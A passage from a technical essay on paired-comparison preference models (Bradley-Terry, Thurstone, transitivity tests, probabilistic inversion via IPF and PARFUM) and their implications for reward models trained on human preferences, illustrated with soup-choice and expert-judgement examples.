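| 13: polyimide insulation, sharply curved bundle | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.260 |
| 10: sharply curved bundle, low vibration | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| 14: thick aluminium wire | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

The highest rate is about 33 times the lowest. The 90% bounds are joint, meaning that all 15 intervals should simultaneously contain their true values 90% of the time.

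Environment 10 resembles the wiring for emergency path lighting, whose failures airlines must report. Linzey, Traskos and Mazzuchi (2010), in *Development of the Electrical Wiring Interconnection System Risk Assessment Tool*, used those failure data to convert the relative rates into absolute ones, but questioned whether the scaling was appropriate. An error in the lighting rate would throw off every other rate by the same factor, and the bounds in the table do not allow for this.

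### Simulating the raters again

The usual way to put error bars on a scale is to ask what other answers the same study might have produced. Suppose 100 diners compare lentil and chicken soup, and 60 prefer lentil. Cooke's procedure would go as follows.

1. Fit the model to the real answers. The gap between the scores is log(60/40), or 0.405.
2. Simulate 100 new diners who each choose lentil with probability 60%. Perhaps 57 do.
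3. Fit the model to the simulated answers, keeping any anchors at their original values. This time the gap is log(57/43), or 0.282.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 simulated gaps, then drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The rest form a 90% band, here from about 0.08 to 0.75.

Cooke's software does this for Bradley-Terry and case C, but not for case B. For Thurstone's Case V, *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo* reports that the variation in simulated scores is predictable from the number of items and observations. An analyst can therefore work out a confidence interval without running a new simulation each time.

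The simulated error bars are too narrow because the procedure treats every answer as if it came from a different rater. Cooke argues that this is approximately right when there are many experts, even though each one judges all the pairs, but one rater's taste affects several answers at once. A diner who loves lentils, for example, will choose lentil soup over every rival. If every rater ranks $n$ items consistently but the group has no common order, the sampling variance of the scores is $(n+1)/3$ times what independent answers would give. For 15 items, the true error bars would be 2.3 times as wide as the simulated ones. By the same calculation, the 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking of nine responses would carry as much information as about 11 independent comparisons.

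Resampling whole raters, with all their answers, avoids the problem. An analyst can also model the dependence directly, as Merrick, van Dorp and Singh did with expert judgements for a risk assessment of the Washington State Ferries. Neither method helps much when there are few raters.

### Large-sample and Bayesian intervals

For two items, a formula can replace the simulation. If $N$ independent raters compare them once each and a share $p$ prefers the first, the standard error of the gap is approximately

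$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N p (1-p)}}$$

For 60 out of 100 diners, the standard error is 0.204. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors gives a 90% interval from 0.07 to 0.74, almost the same as the simulated band. If the 100 answers came from only ten diners who each gave the same answer ten times, the standard error would be 0.645.

With more items, precision also depends on how well the compared pairs connect the items, as Vojnović and Yun (2017) show in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*. Suppose four soups are equally popular. If 100 diners compare the first with the second, 100 the second with the third, and 100 the third with the fourth, the estimated gap between the scores of the first and fourth soups has a standard error of 0.35. Spreading the same 300 answers evenly over all six pairs reduces it to 0.20.

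A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which gives how plausible each value was before the data came in, and updates it with the comparisons. *A Bayesian Paired Comparison Approach for Relative Accident Probability Assessment* (Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues, 2004) applied this method to accidents too rare to leave much data. If the canteen manager's prior treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the 90% interval for the gap again runs from 0.07 to 0.74.

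The methods give different results when data are scarce. All three diners in the earlier example preferred lentil to chicken. On that pair alone, the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite and every simulated diner chooses lentil, so the simulation produces no usable band. The Bayesian interval for the share who prefer lentil runs from 47% to 99%, which fairly reflects the uncertainty left by three answers.

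The drawback is that the prior now influences the result. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, discuss conditions that a good prior should meet. One is that it treats winning and losing symmetrically, so that asking which item is worse leads to the same scale as asking which is better. Independent normal priors meet all the conditions, but some common alternatives do not. Jayasinghe and colleagues also repeat a warning that choosing the next pair based on earlier answers can make a scale look more reliable than it is. Their own method chooses pairs this way, but they prove that it still converges on the right scores if it sometimes picks a pair at random.

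Sometimes the analyst only needs an item's rank. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) puts an interval around each item's average rank among the raters, without assuming any scale. It then counts how many of the other items' intervals overlap that interval, lie wholly above it, or lie wholly below it. The same counting works for the wiring data. Three other environments have upper bounds above environment 6's lower bound of 0.150, so environment 6 could be anywhere from the most severe to the fourth most severe.

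### A 60/40 split with more raters

Now suppose 10,000 diners choose between lentil and chicken, and 6,000 prefer lentil. The gap is still 0.405, but its standard error falls from 0.204 to 0.020.

| Independent diners | Gap in scores | Standard error | 90% interval for the share preferring lentil | Diners who prefer chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.405 | 0.204 | 52% to 68% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 0.020 | 59% to 61% | 40% |

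The manager can now be almost certain that most diners prefer lentil, but two in five still want chicken. Simulated, large-sample and Bayesian intervals all measure only the estimation error in the gap, and they assume that the model is right, which needs a separate test. They do not measure how much the diners disagree. Comer and colleagues made a similar distinction in the reactor study. Their confidence limits showed how much an estimate would vary if similar instructors repeated the exercise. They separately asked the instructors how much the error probability itself would vary between good and bad working conditions, and adding more instructors would not narrow that range.

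## Testing whether one scale can hold the group's preferences

Error bars on a Bradley-Terry scale mean little if no set of scores could reproduce the group's preference shares. An analyst can check this with two tests on any three items. The shares pass the first if Bradley-Terry scores could produce them. They pass the second, which is weaker, if a group of consistent raters could produce them, even if every rater has a different ranking.

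### Odds around a cycle

Suppose diners compare lentil soup with chicken, chicken with fish, and fish with lentil. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of preferring item $i$ to item $j$ are $V_i/V_j$. Multiplying the odds around the cycle cancels every $V$, so the shares $p_{ij}$ who prefer $i$ to $j$ must satisfy

$$\frac{p_{12}}{1-p_{12}}\cdot\frac{p_{23}}{1-p_{23}}\cdot\frac{p_{31}}{1-p_{31}} = 1$$

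*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the converse also holds. If the product is 1 around every cycle and no share is 0 or 100%, some set of scores reproduces all the shares exactly.

Data that fail this test may still fit on a single scale, because the logistic curve may be the only thing wrong. If 75% of diners prefer lentil to chicken and 75% prefer chicken to fish, Bradley-Terry requires 90% to prefer lentil to fish. If the real share is 80%, a curve that levels off sooner would fit. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the data, alternating between fitting the scores and fitting a curve whose only constraint is that it never falls. But if the real share is 70%, no such curve will fit, because the score gap between lentil and fish is the sum of the other two gaps, and a larger gap can't produce a smaller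 share.

### Rankings instead of scores

Now suppose only that each rater has a ranking without ties. Consider three statements: lentil is better than chicken, chicken is better than fish, and fish is better than lentil. Any ranking makes one or two of them true, because a rater for whom all three were true, or all three false, would be going in a circle. The average number of true statements per rater is the sum of the three shares, so

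$$1 \le p_{12} + p_{23} + p_{31} \le 2$$

The economist Jacob Marschak proved that this condition is also sufficient, as Neslo recounts. Whenever it holds, some distribution of rankings reproduces the three shares, so they are feasible. Shares that pass the Bradley-Terry test always pass this one, because the model can be read as a race between the items, and every race ranks them.

| Lentil over chicken | Chicken over fish | Fish over lentil | Product of odds | Sum of shares | Fits Bradley-Terry | Fits some mix of rankings |
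|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1.75 | No | Yes |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 8 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 12.7 | 2.1 | No | No |

The second row could come from two camps of diners, with three quarters ranking the soups lentil, chicken, fish and the other quarter ranking them in reverse. Under Bradley-Terry, 75% agreement on lentil over chicken and on chicken over fish implies 90% agreement on lentil over fish. Here it stays at 75% because the same quarter disagrees on every pair.

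The third row is the Condorcet paradox. A third of the diners rank the soups lentil, chicken, fish; a third chicken, fish, lentil; and a third fish, lentil, chicken. Two thirds therefore prefer lentil to chicken, two thirds chicken to fish, and two thirds fish to lentil, so no scores can agree with all three majorities, whatever the curve. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, a reward can match every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The items in any longer cycle include three that form a cycle, so checking triples is enough. Each diner's ranking is consistent, so screening out inconsistent raters would not remove the cycle.

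In the last row, the diners make 2.1 statements true on average. A consistent diner makes at most two true and a diner who goes in a circle can make three true, so at least 10% of the diners must have gone in circles. This assumes that the same diners answered all three questions. If a separate group of 100 diners answered each question, a population with true shares of two thirds would produce a sum of 2.1 or more about 12% of the time. When shares are infeasible, an analyst can still use the PARFUM algorithm to look for the closest distribution.

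Passing either test is weak evidence that the raters are consistent. If half the raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences, every share is 50% and the data pass both tests. Random errors also pull shares towards 50%, so careless ratings make the data look more feasible.

Neslo extends Marschak's condition to ties by counting everyone who finds the first item at least as good as the second. The sum must then lie between 1 and 3, reaching 3 when everybody is indifferent. This version is too weak when the analyst also knows who is indifferent. In one of Neslo's examples, 60% of commuters prefer the car to one bus line, 80% prefer it to another, and all commuters find the two lines equally good. The sum is 1.8, so Neslo concludes that a suitable distribution of utilities exists. But anyone who finds the two lines equally good must rank the car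 the same way against both, so the 60% and the 80% would have to be equal.

### More than three items

With more items, each ranking can be written as a list with a one or a zero for each pair. A group's preference shares are an average of such lists. The set of all possible averages is a many-sided solid called the *linear ordering polytope*, and the shares are feasible if they lie inside it or on its surface. Marschak's inequalities describe some of its faces.

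In 2011 Neslo wrote that nobody had found necessary and sufficient conditions for more than three items, but also cited a proof by Theodore Motzkin that Marschak's inequalities, applied to every triple, are sufficient for up to five. An example with six items shows that they are not always sufficient beyond that. A canteen serves three soups and three salads, each numbered 1 to 3. Every diner prefers each salad to the two soups with different numbers, but for each number, half of the diners prefer the soup to the salad. The diners are evenly split between any two soups and between any two salads. These preferences satisfy Marschak's inequalities for every triple.

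However, no consistent group could give these answers. A diner who prefers soup 1 to salad 1 must also rank salad 2 above soup 1 and salad 1 above soup 2, and so prefers salad 2 to soup 2. By the same reasoning, no diner can prefer more than one soup to the salad with the same number. The half of the diners who prefer each soup to its salad would therefore have to be a separate group for each of the three pairs, and the groups would add up to 150% of the diners.

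Later work has not produced a usable general test. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports that complete conditions are still known only for small numbers of items. For eight items, the polytope has at least 488,602,996 faces, each with its own inequality. A short general list of inequalities is unlikely, because finding the single ranking that best fits a set of paired comparisons is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) considers only the simplest kind of face and reports that describing even those is infeasible for this polytope.

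An analyst with one set of shares can skip the general conditions and use linear programming to search directly for weights on the rankings that reproduce those shares. Eight items have 40,320 rankings, which a computer can handle easily. The 15 environments in the aircraft wiring study have 1.3 trillion, too many to list, so larger problems call for methods that generate or sample rankings.

### The red bus and the blue bus

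Bradley-Terry also has a standard extension to choices among three or more items, in which an item's chance of being chosen is its $V$ divided by the sum of $V$ over all the items on offer. The ratio between two items' chances therefore does not depend on which other items are on offer, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The usual objection to assuming that a new option leaves the ratio between existing choices unchanged uses an example about buses. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If nobody cares about the colour, half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers was 1. If it stays at 1 and the two kinds of bus are equally popular, a third of commuters choose each option, so painting the buses raises the share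 of commuters who take one from half to two thirds.

Neslo replies that the story does not distinguish a group split between firm preferences for red and blue from a group that is indifferent between them and chooses at random. In the utility distributions Neslo recovered for the two cases, the car came first for 33% of the split group and 50% of the indifferent group. Neslo concludes that independence of irrelevant alternatives holds in both cases once the analyst tells them apart.

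The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify the assumption. In the indifferent group, the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers is 1 before the painting and 2 afterwards, so the property fails on Neslo's own definition. Neslo counts it as holding because nobody's preference between the car and the red bus has changed, but that is a different condition from the one in the definition.

The property can also fail when nobody is indifferent. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to both buses and half prefer both buses to the car. Within each half, 50% slightly prefer the red bus and 50% slightly prefer the blue bus. Every pair splits 50-50, yet the car is the first choice of half the commuters. If all six rankings were equally common, every pair would also split 50-50, but the car would be the first choice of only a third. The shares differ because people who like one bus in the first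 case also like the other. Neslo's 33% reflects a starting distribution in which the utilities were independent, an assumption that the paired comparisons neither confirmed nor changed.

Paired comparisons therefore can't distinguish the two towns. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar general result that pairs alone cannot identify the types of rater in a group, so rankings of three or more responses are needed.

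### Why an even split matters for a reward model

A reward model gives two responses the same score whether raters are indifferent between them or evenly split. If raters are indifferent, the language model can safely give either response. If they are split, either response will disappoint half the users, so asking what the user wants or offering both might be better.

Xing adds a third possibility, that one response is much better but few raters notice why. The worse response might contain a subtle error that takes effort to find. Repeating the question would help identify a split group, but indifferent raters and raters who missed the error might both answer at random. Telling those two apart takes expert help or more time per question.

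Large numbers of votes can hide this kind of structure. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 language models from Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. The best single ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 70% in only 10.3% of votes. When the team fitted a separate ranking for each language, the scores were much further apart than in random groups of votes. They conclude that what looks like noise is a mixture of groups with coherent but conflicting opinions. However, some of the conflict may come from models performing better in some languages than in others, rather than from differences in taste. For example, a model that writes bad Korean will lose votes in Korean for reasons that speakers of other languages would accept.

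The bus problem arises in practice when raters pick the best of several responses. Suppose 60% of raters like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, and they choose among two detailed answers and one short one. If the detailed answers get 30% each and the short one gets 40%, the short answer's fitted reward is higher by log(4/3), or 0.29, even though most raters prefer detailed answers.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows this reversal in a real reward model. The experiment used one prompt, about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and had GPT-4 simulate raters who chose GPT-4's more detailed answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases when trained on pairs, but did worse than guessing when trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. InstructGPT avoided this error by breaking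 its rankings into pairs.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Other items can still have some influence when raters compare only two at a time. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preference shares are closest to the real ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over pairs according to how often raters compared them. These comparison frequencies can change which item scores highest if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but they don't affect what the fit converges to if it is true.

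Suppose 55% of diners prefer lentil to chicken, 55% prefer lentil to fish, and 80% prefer chicken to fish. These shares can occur together, and a majority prefers lentil to each of the other dishes. The table shows the shares that Bradley-Terry predicts when fitted to unlimited data.

| Pair | Real share | Fit with all pairs compared equally often | Fit with lentil and chicken compared ten times as often as the other pairs |
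|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil over chicken | 55% | 45% | 54% |
| Lentil over fish | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Chicken over fish | 80% | 70% | 66% |

When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks items by their average share against all the others, called the Borda count. This is 62.5% for chicken and 55% for lentil, so chicken comes first, and there is a case for that ranking. But when diners compare lentil with chicken more often, lentil comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. With more data, the error bars would shrink around either ranking.

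Xing constructs a similar reversal in which every majority is right but the fit is still wrong, because raters notice some differences more easily than others.

Taking fish off the menu would also put lentil first. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in voting theory that a group's ranking of two items should not depend on a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a simulation with the same result. A language model trained on two options nearly always gave the majority's favourite, but when a third option was added, it nearly always gave the other of the original two.

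Near-copies have a similar effect. A second fish soup, identical to the first, would raise chicken's average to 68% and leave lentil's at 55%. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that chatbots may often produce such copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy should leave the reward function unchanged.

In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, more data made the scores converge on the same target whether or not the Bradley-Terry model was true. But with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the model was false, compared with 2.8 when it was true. A developer who checked only whether the scores had converged would miss this difference.

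Pukdee and colleagues also suggest checking how the data were made. Bradley-Terry holds automatically if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other, but it may well fail if someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one. They acknowledge that independence is difficult to test in real text.

### How often real preferences break the rules

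The best evidence from human raters also comes from Arena. Xing tested 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models and found that the log-odds summed around cycles departed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008), so no single set of scores fits those votes. But the votes ranked models, and users wrote their own prompts, so different pairs of models may have faced different questions. Some of the misfit may come from those differences, which would not arise when a reward model scores responses to a single prompt.

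Violation rates are easier to measure for language models used as judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, had three models compare long answers to questions and counted the triples of answers whose comparisons formed a cycle. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, while random choices would give 25%. These cycles occur within one model's judgments, but a single model may also behave like a divided group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds significant cycles in models' repeated choices and explains them as a mixture of several consistent orderings. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses the linear ordering polytope to test for such mixtures.

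Some figures that look like violation rates come from assumed or constructed preferences rather than measurements of real raters. Liu, Long and colleagues report that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three items give a majority cycle, and prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Both results assume randomly generated preferences, but real raters agree more than random preferences would. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on cycles that its researchers constructed, for example by judging one pair of responses on honesty and the next on helpfulness.

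A test can miss a cycle in the majorities when there are too few data, so finding no violation isn't evidence that there are no cycles. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) reverses the usual test by assuming a cycle until the data rule it out. By Toyoda's formula, ruling out a cycle among three soups takes about 17 independent answers per pair if every majority is 75%, and about 105 if every majority is 60%. Most reward-model data have only two responses per prompt, so they contain no triples to test.

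## Recovering a distribution of utilities by probabilistic inversion

When no single utility scale reproduces a group's preference shares, a mixture of raters with different utilities may still do so. Probabilistic inversion looks for such a mixture. The analyst simulates thousands of raters with random utilities, works out how each would answer, and adjusts their weights until the weighted answers match the real group's shares.

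### The definition

Ordinary inversion starts from a known function $g$ and an observed value $y$, and finds an $x$ for which $g(x) = y$. Probabilistic inversion does the same with distributions. Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, call a random vector $X$ a probabilistic inverse of a function $G$ at a random vector $Y$ if

$$G(X) \sim Y$$

where $\sim$ means "has the same distribution as".

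For preferences, $X = (U_1, \dots, U_n)$ holds the utilities that a randomly chosen rater assigns to the $n$ items. The function $G$ turns utilities into answers, because a rater prefers item $i$ to item $j$ whenever $U_i > U_j$. Anyone who knew the distribution of utilities could calculate every preference share. The analyst knows only the shares $p_{ij}$ and needs a distribution for which

$$P(U_i > U_j) = p_{ij} \quad \text{for every pair}$$

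These equations fix the share for each pair, but not how often two answers occur together, so more than one distribution can satisfy them.

Neslo and Cooke considered a more direct method, which is to find all the utilities that would produce each rater's answers and pool the results. They rejected it because no utilities can produce the answers of a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas a method that uses shares can still search for the closest fit. But shares don't record which answers came from the same person. If the raters are consistent and the analyst knows who gave each answer, the direct method preserves more of the data.

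### Two assumptions

The first assumption, introduced in the background section, is that everyone ranks two outer reference points the same way, so each rater's utilities run from 0 to 1. Neslo and Cooke call such a group *orientable*.

The analyst also has to choose a starting distribution. Cooke's software draws each item's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so at the start every pair splits 50-50 and all rankings are equally common. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst has no guidance on which one to use, and the choice affects the result wherever the shares don't determine it.

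### Two items by hand

The simplest case has two items and one preference share. *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with 10,000 samples and a target share of 80% for item 1.

Each sample is an imaginary rater with two random utilities and starts with a weight of 0.0001. About 5,000 of the samples prefer item 1. For these to make up 80% of the total weight, each needs a weight of 0.8/5,000, or 0.00016. The other 5,000 make up the remaining 20%, so each needs a weight of 0.00004. The utilities do not change.

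The new mean utilities follow from a fact about uniform random numbers. When we draw two of them, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. Item 1 has the larger utility for 80% of the weight, so its mean is

$$0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.6$$

and item 2's mean is 0.4. Each utility has a standard deviation of about 0.27, slightly less than the 0.29 it had at the start. This is not an error bar. It describes how much utilities vary from one rater to another, and it would be the same if the 80% came from eight raters out of ten or 8,000 out of 10,000.

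Fitting Bradley-Terry to the same data gives a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. That gap also implies that 20% of raters prefer item 2, but the model assigns only one score to each item. The reweighted sample contains 5,000 imaginary raters who prefer item 2, and an analyst can look up the utility each of them assigns to any other item in the study.

The two methods differ most when everyone agrees. As the share $p$ approaches 100%, the Bradley-Terry gap grows without limit, but the gap between the mean utilities is $(2p-1)/3$ and never exceeds 1/3. A single label on a pair of responses, which is all that most reward-model data provide, would give mean utilities of 2/3 and 1/3. These values are finite, but they imply that no rater in the population prefers the second response, and one label is not enough evidence for that.

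### One round of IPF

With several shares to match, adjusting the weights for one usually spoils the others. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) goes through the shares in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them fit. At each step it multiplies every sample's weight by

$$\frac{\text{target share of the answer this sample gives}}{\text{current share of that answer}}$$

Neslo and Cooke demonstrate this with four items and ten samples. Raters choose their favourite from items 1, 2 and 3, then their favourite from items 2, 3 and 4. (The method works the same way for choices from three items as for pairs.) In the first question, 50% choose item 1, 30% item 2 and 20% item 3. In the second, 25% choose item 2, 50% item 3 and 25% item 4.

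Two of the ten samples favour item 1 in the first question, three favour item 2 and five favour item 3. The first step therefore multiplies the weights of the samples that favour item 1 by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the weights of those that favour item 3 by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The other weights stay the same. The second step does the same for the second question, using the new weights. The table gives the weight of each sample, with identical rows combined.

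| Samples | Favourite of 1, 2, 3 | Favourite of 2, 3, 4 | Start | After first step | After second step | After 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| 5 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
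| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.355 |

After one round, the second question fits exactly, but the share choosing item 1 in the first question has fallen from 50% to 44%. The next round starts from this result. After five rounds that share is 49.99%, and after 17 rounds all the shares are correct to seven decimal places.

### One round of PARFUM

PARFUM adjusts the starting weights to each question separately and averages the two results. For example, sample 9 gets a weight of 0.25 when the weights fit the first question alone. Fitting the second question alone leaves it at 0.1, because half the samples already favour item 3 there. Its new weight is the average, 0.175.

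After this round, neither question matches its target. Item 1 has 34% in the first question instead of 50%, and item 3 has 45.5% in the second. PARFUM takes 75 rounds to converge, and its final weights differ from IPF's by at most about 0.0003.

### Correlations from ten samples

The utilities were independent in the starting distribution, but reweighting can make them correlated. A positive correlation between two items means raters who value one highly tend to value the other highly too. A Bradley-Terry scale cannot represent these correlations.

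The correlations that Neslo and Cooke report for the IPF solution do not follow from their own samples and weights. They note that their correlation matrix is mathematically impossible and attribute this to rounding and the small sample, but neither would explain errors this large. The table compares their figures with the correct ones and with those that IPF would give for the same shares with unlimited samples.

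| Items | As printed | Correct for the ten samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 0.53 | −0.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Neslo and Cooke conclude that someone who places a high value on item 2 probably does the same for item 1. The ten samples support this, but mostly because the utilities of items 1 and 2 happened to have a correlation of 0.37 before any reweighting. With unlimited samples, the correlation is slightly negative. The mean utilities are also unreliable, since item 3 has the lowest mean in the ten-sample solution (0.25) but would have the second highest with unlimited samples (0.51).

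One reason is that the ten samples leave out some kinds of rater. A sixth of raters in the starting distribution would choose item 1 in the first question and item 4 in the second, but none of the samples represents such a rater, and reweighting cannot add one. Neslo and Cooke used ten samples only for demonstration and say that real applications need far more.

### What IPF converges to

The ten samples can reproduce the target shares in more than one way. Sample 8 could have any weight from 0 to 0.2, as long as the other weights changed to compensate. IPF gives it 0.145. Of all the solutions, IPF finds the one closest to the starting weights, as measured by relative information:

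$$I(q \mid p) = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell \log \frac{q_\ell}{p_\ell}$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the starting weight of sample $\ell$ and $q_\ell$ is its new weight. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is also used to keep a language model close to its starting point during training. It is 0 if the weights have not changed, 0.39 for the IPF solution, and at least 0.60 for any solution that gives sample 8 a weight of 0.05. The aim is to change the weights no more than the shares require.

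The Dutch engineer J. Kruithof described IPF in a 1937 article on telephone traffic, and Deming and Stephan rediscovered it in 1940 as a way to adjust census-style tables. Imre Csiszár proved in 1975 that it converges to the closest solution. *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets* (Dykstra, 1985) restates the theorem for a finite number of possible outcomes, which is the case for a list of samples. The proof requires that there is a solution that gives no weight to any outcome that had none at the start. Ludger Rüschendorf extended the result to continuous distributions in 1995, under some extra conditions.

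PARFUM's solution is slightly further from the starting distribution than IPF's. Du and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a model of how a pollution plume spreads, using 10,000 samples and 200 rounds. Both matched the experts' estimates, with relative information of 0.817 for IPF and 0.822 for PARFUM. There is therefore little reason to use the slower algorithm when a solution exists.

### When no solution exists

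The section on testing gave an example of infeasible shares, in which 70% of diners preferred lentil soup to chicken, 70% preferred chicken to fish, and 70% preferred fish to lentil soup.

If an analyst applies IPF anyway, the weights never settle. Each step makes one pair's share exactly 70% and pushes the others below it. At the end of every cycle the shares are 63%, 67% and 70%, in the order the algorithm visits the pairs, so the pair visited last gets the 70%. Vomlel's *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model* describes the same tendency to cycle whenever the targets conflict and proposes another algorithm that converges.

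PARFUM settles at 66.7% for all three pairs. Cooke says that it "distributes the pain" equally. More exactly, PARFUM looks for the weights $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_{m} I\big(q^{(m)} \mid p\big)$$

where $q^{(m)}$ is the result of adjusting $p$ to fit share $m$ alone. Each term measures how far the weights would have to move to satisfy one share, so the sum measures the total conflict. If a solution exists, the minimum is 0.

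Cooke introduced PARFUM's averaging step in 1994. Du and colleagues turned it into a repeated procedure and proved that the change from one round to the next shrinks to zero. They also proved that if a solution exists and PARFUM converges, it converges to a solution. These results do not quite prove that PARFUM converges, because steps that keep shrinking can still add up to endless drift.

Neslo and Cooke credit the missing proof to František Matúš, in a 2007 manuscript that was unpublished when they wrote and seems to have remained so. *The Information Geometry of Bregman Divergences and Some Applications in Multi-Expert Reasoning* (2014) credits Matúš with studying this combination of fitting and averaging, and proves that its fixed points are exactly the distributions that minimise the sum, provided every probability is above zero. Convergence also appears to follow from a 1984 theorem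 by Csiszár and Gábor Tusnády about alternating between two convex sets, because each round of PARFUM finds the best $q^{(m)}$ for a given $p$ and then the best $p$ for those $q^{(m)}$. An analyst can therefore rely on PARFUM to converge, though it may take a long time.

Conflicting targets are common, which Cooke attributes to the large number of shares that a set of paired comparisons produces. Du and colleagues also call infeasibility typical in practice. They recommend IPF when a solution exists and PARFUM when none does.

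### Choosing the settings

The first choice is how many samples to draw. Du and colleagues used 10,000 for two quantities and 50,000 for six, and Kurowicka and colleagues used 100,000. Both algorithms can process samples one at a time, so memory doesn't limit the number of samples. Du and colleagues reported that standard optimization methods failed on large problems with conflicting targets.

More targets make a solution harder to find. Kurowicka and colleagues asked 11 experts to rank imaginary animal-borne diseases by severity, in groups of seven. For one group of diseases, they imposed 35 targets, each the share of experts who put a given disease in a given position, and the fitted shares were within about 0.01 of the real ones. For five groups together, they kept only the positions on which at least three experts agreed, which left 53 targets for 27 diseases. Some fitted shares were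 still wrong by about 0.2, which could turn a 60-40 majority into a minority. Kurowicka and colleagues had also restricted the possible utilities by calculating them from nine attributes of each disease, which may account for some of the misfit.

A target of 0 or 100% needs care because it sets the weight of every sample that disagrees to zero, and no later step can restore that weight. Small groups often produce such targets. All three diners in the earlier example preferred lentil soup to chicken, so inversion would give zero weight to every imaginary rater who prefers chicken.

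The analyst must also decide when to stop. Cooke's software stops when the weights change by less than a chosen tolerance from one round to the next. Small changes do not guarantee a good fit, so it is safer to compare the fitted shares with the targets directly. In the infeasible soup example, the end-of-cycle IPF weights soon stop changing, although the shares are 63%, 67% and 70%. PARFUM can also meet the tolerance too early because it converges slowly. On the software's demonstration data, 100 rounds of IPF matched all 15 shares for six policies to four decimal places. PARFUM still had substantial errors after 1,000 rounds and needed 5,000 to match the shares as closely.

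If they differ, the analyst can draw more samples and try again. If the misfit shrinks, the first sample was too small, but if it persists, the targets probably conflict with each other or with the model. Du and colleagues had this problem with a model of bacteria in a chicken processing plant. IPF fitted the last of the model's six quantities perfectly but missed the others. After trying more samples, they concluded that the experts' estimates were incompatible with the model.

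A good fit can still rest on very few samples. If the weights are $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and add up to 1, the *effective sample size* is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_\ell w_\ell^2}$$

The effective sample size is 10,000 when 10,000 samples have equal weights, and 1 when one sample has all the weight. In the two-item example it falls from 10,000 to about 7,400, which does no harm. In the ten-sample example it falls from 10 to 5. Du and colleagues warn that with many conflicting targets, IPF may put nearly all the weight on a few samples and leave some quantities "wildly wrong". The recovered distribution then describes only a few random draws from the starting distribution, however many samples the analyst began with.

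### Why many items are hard

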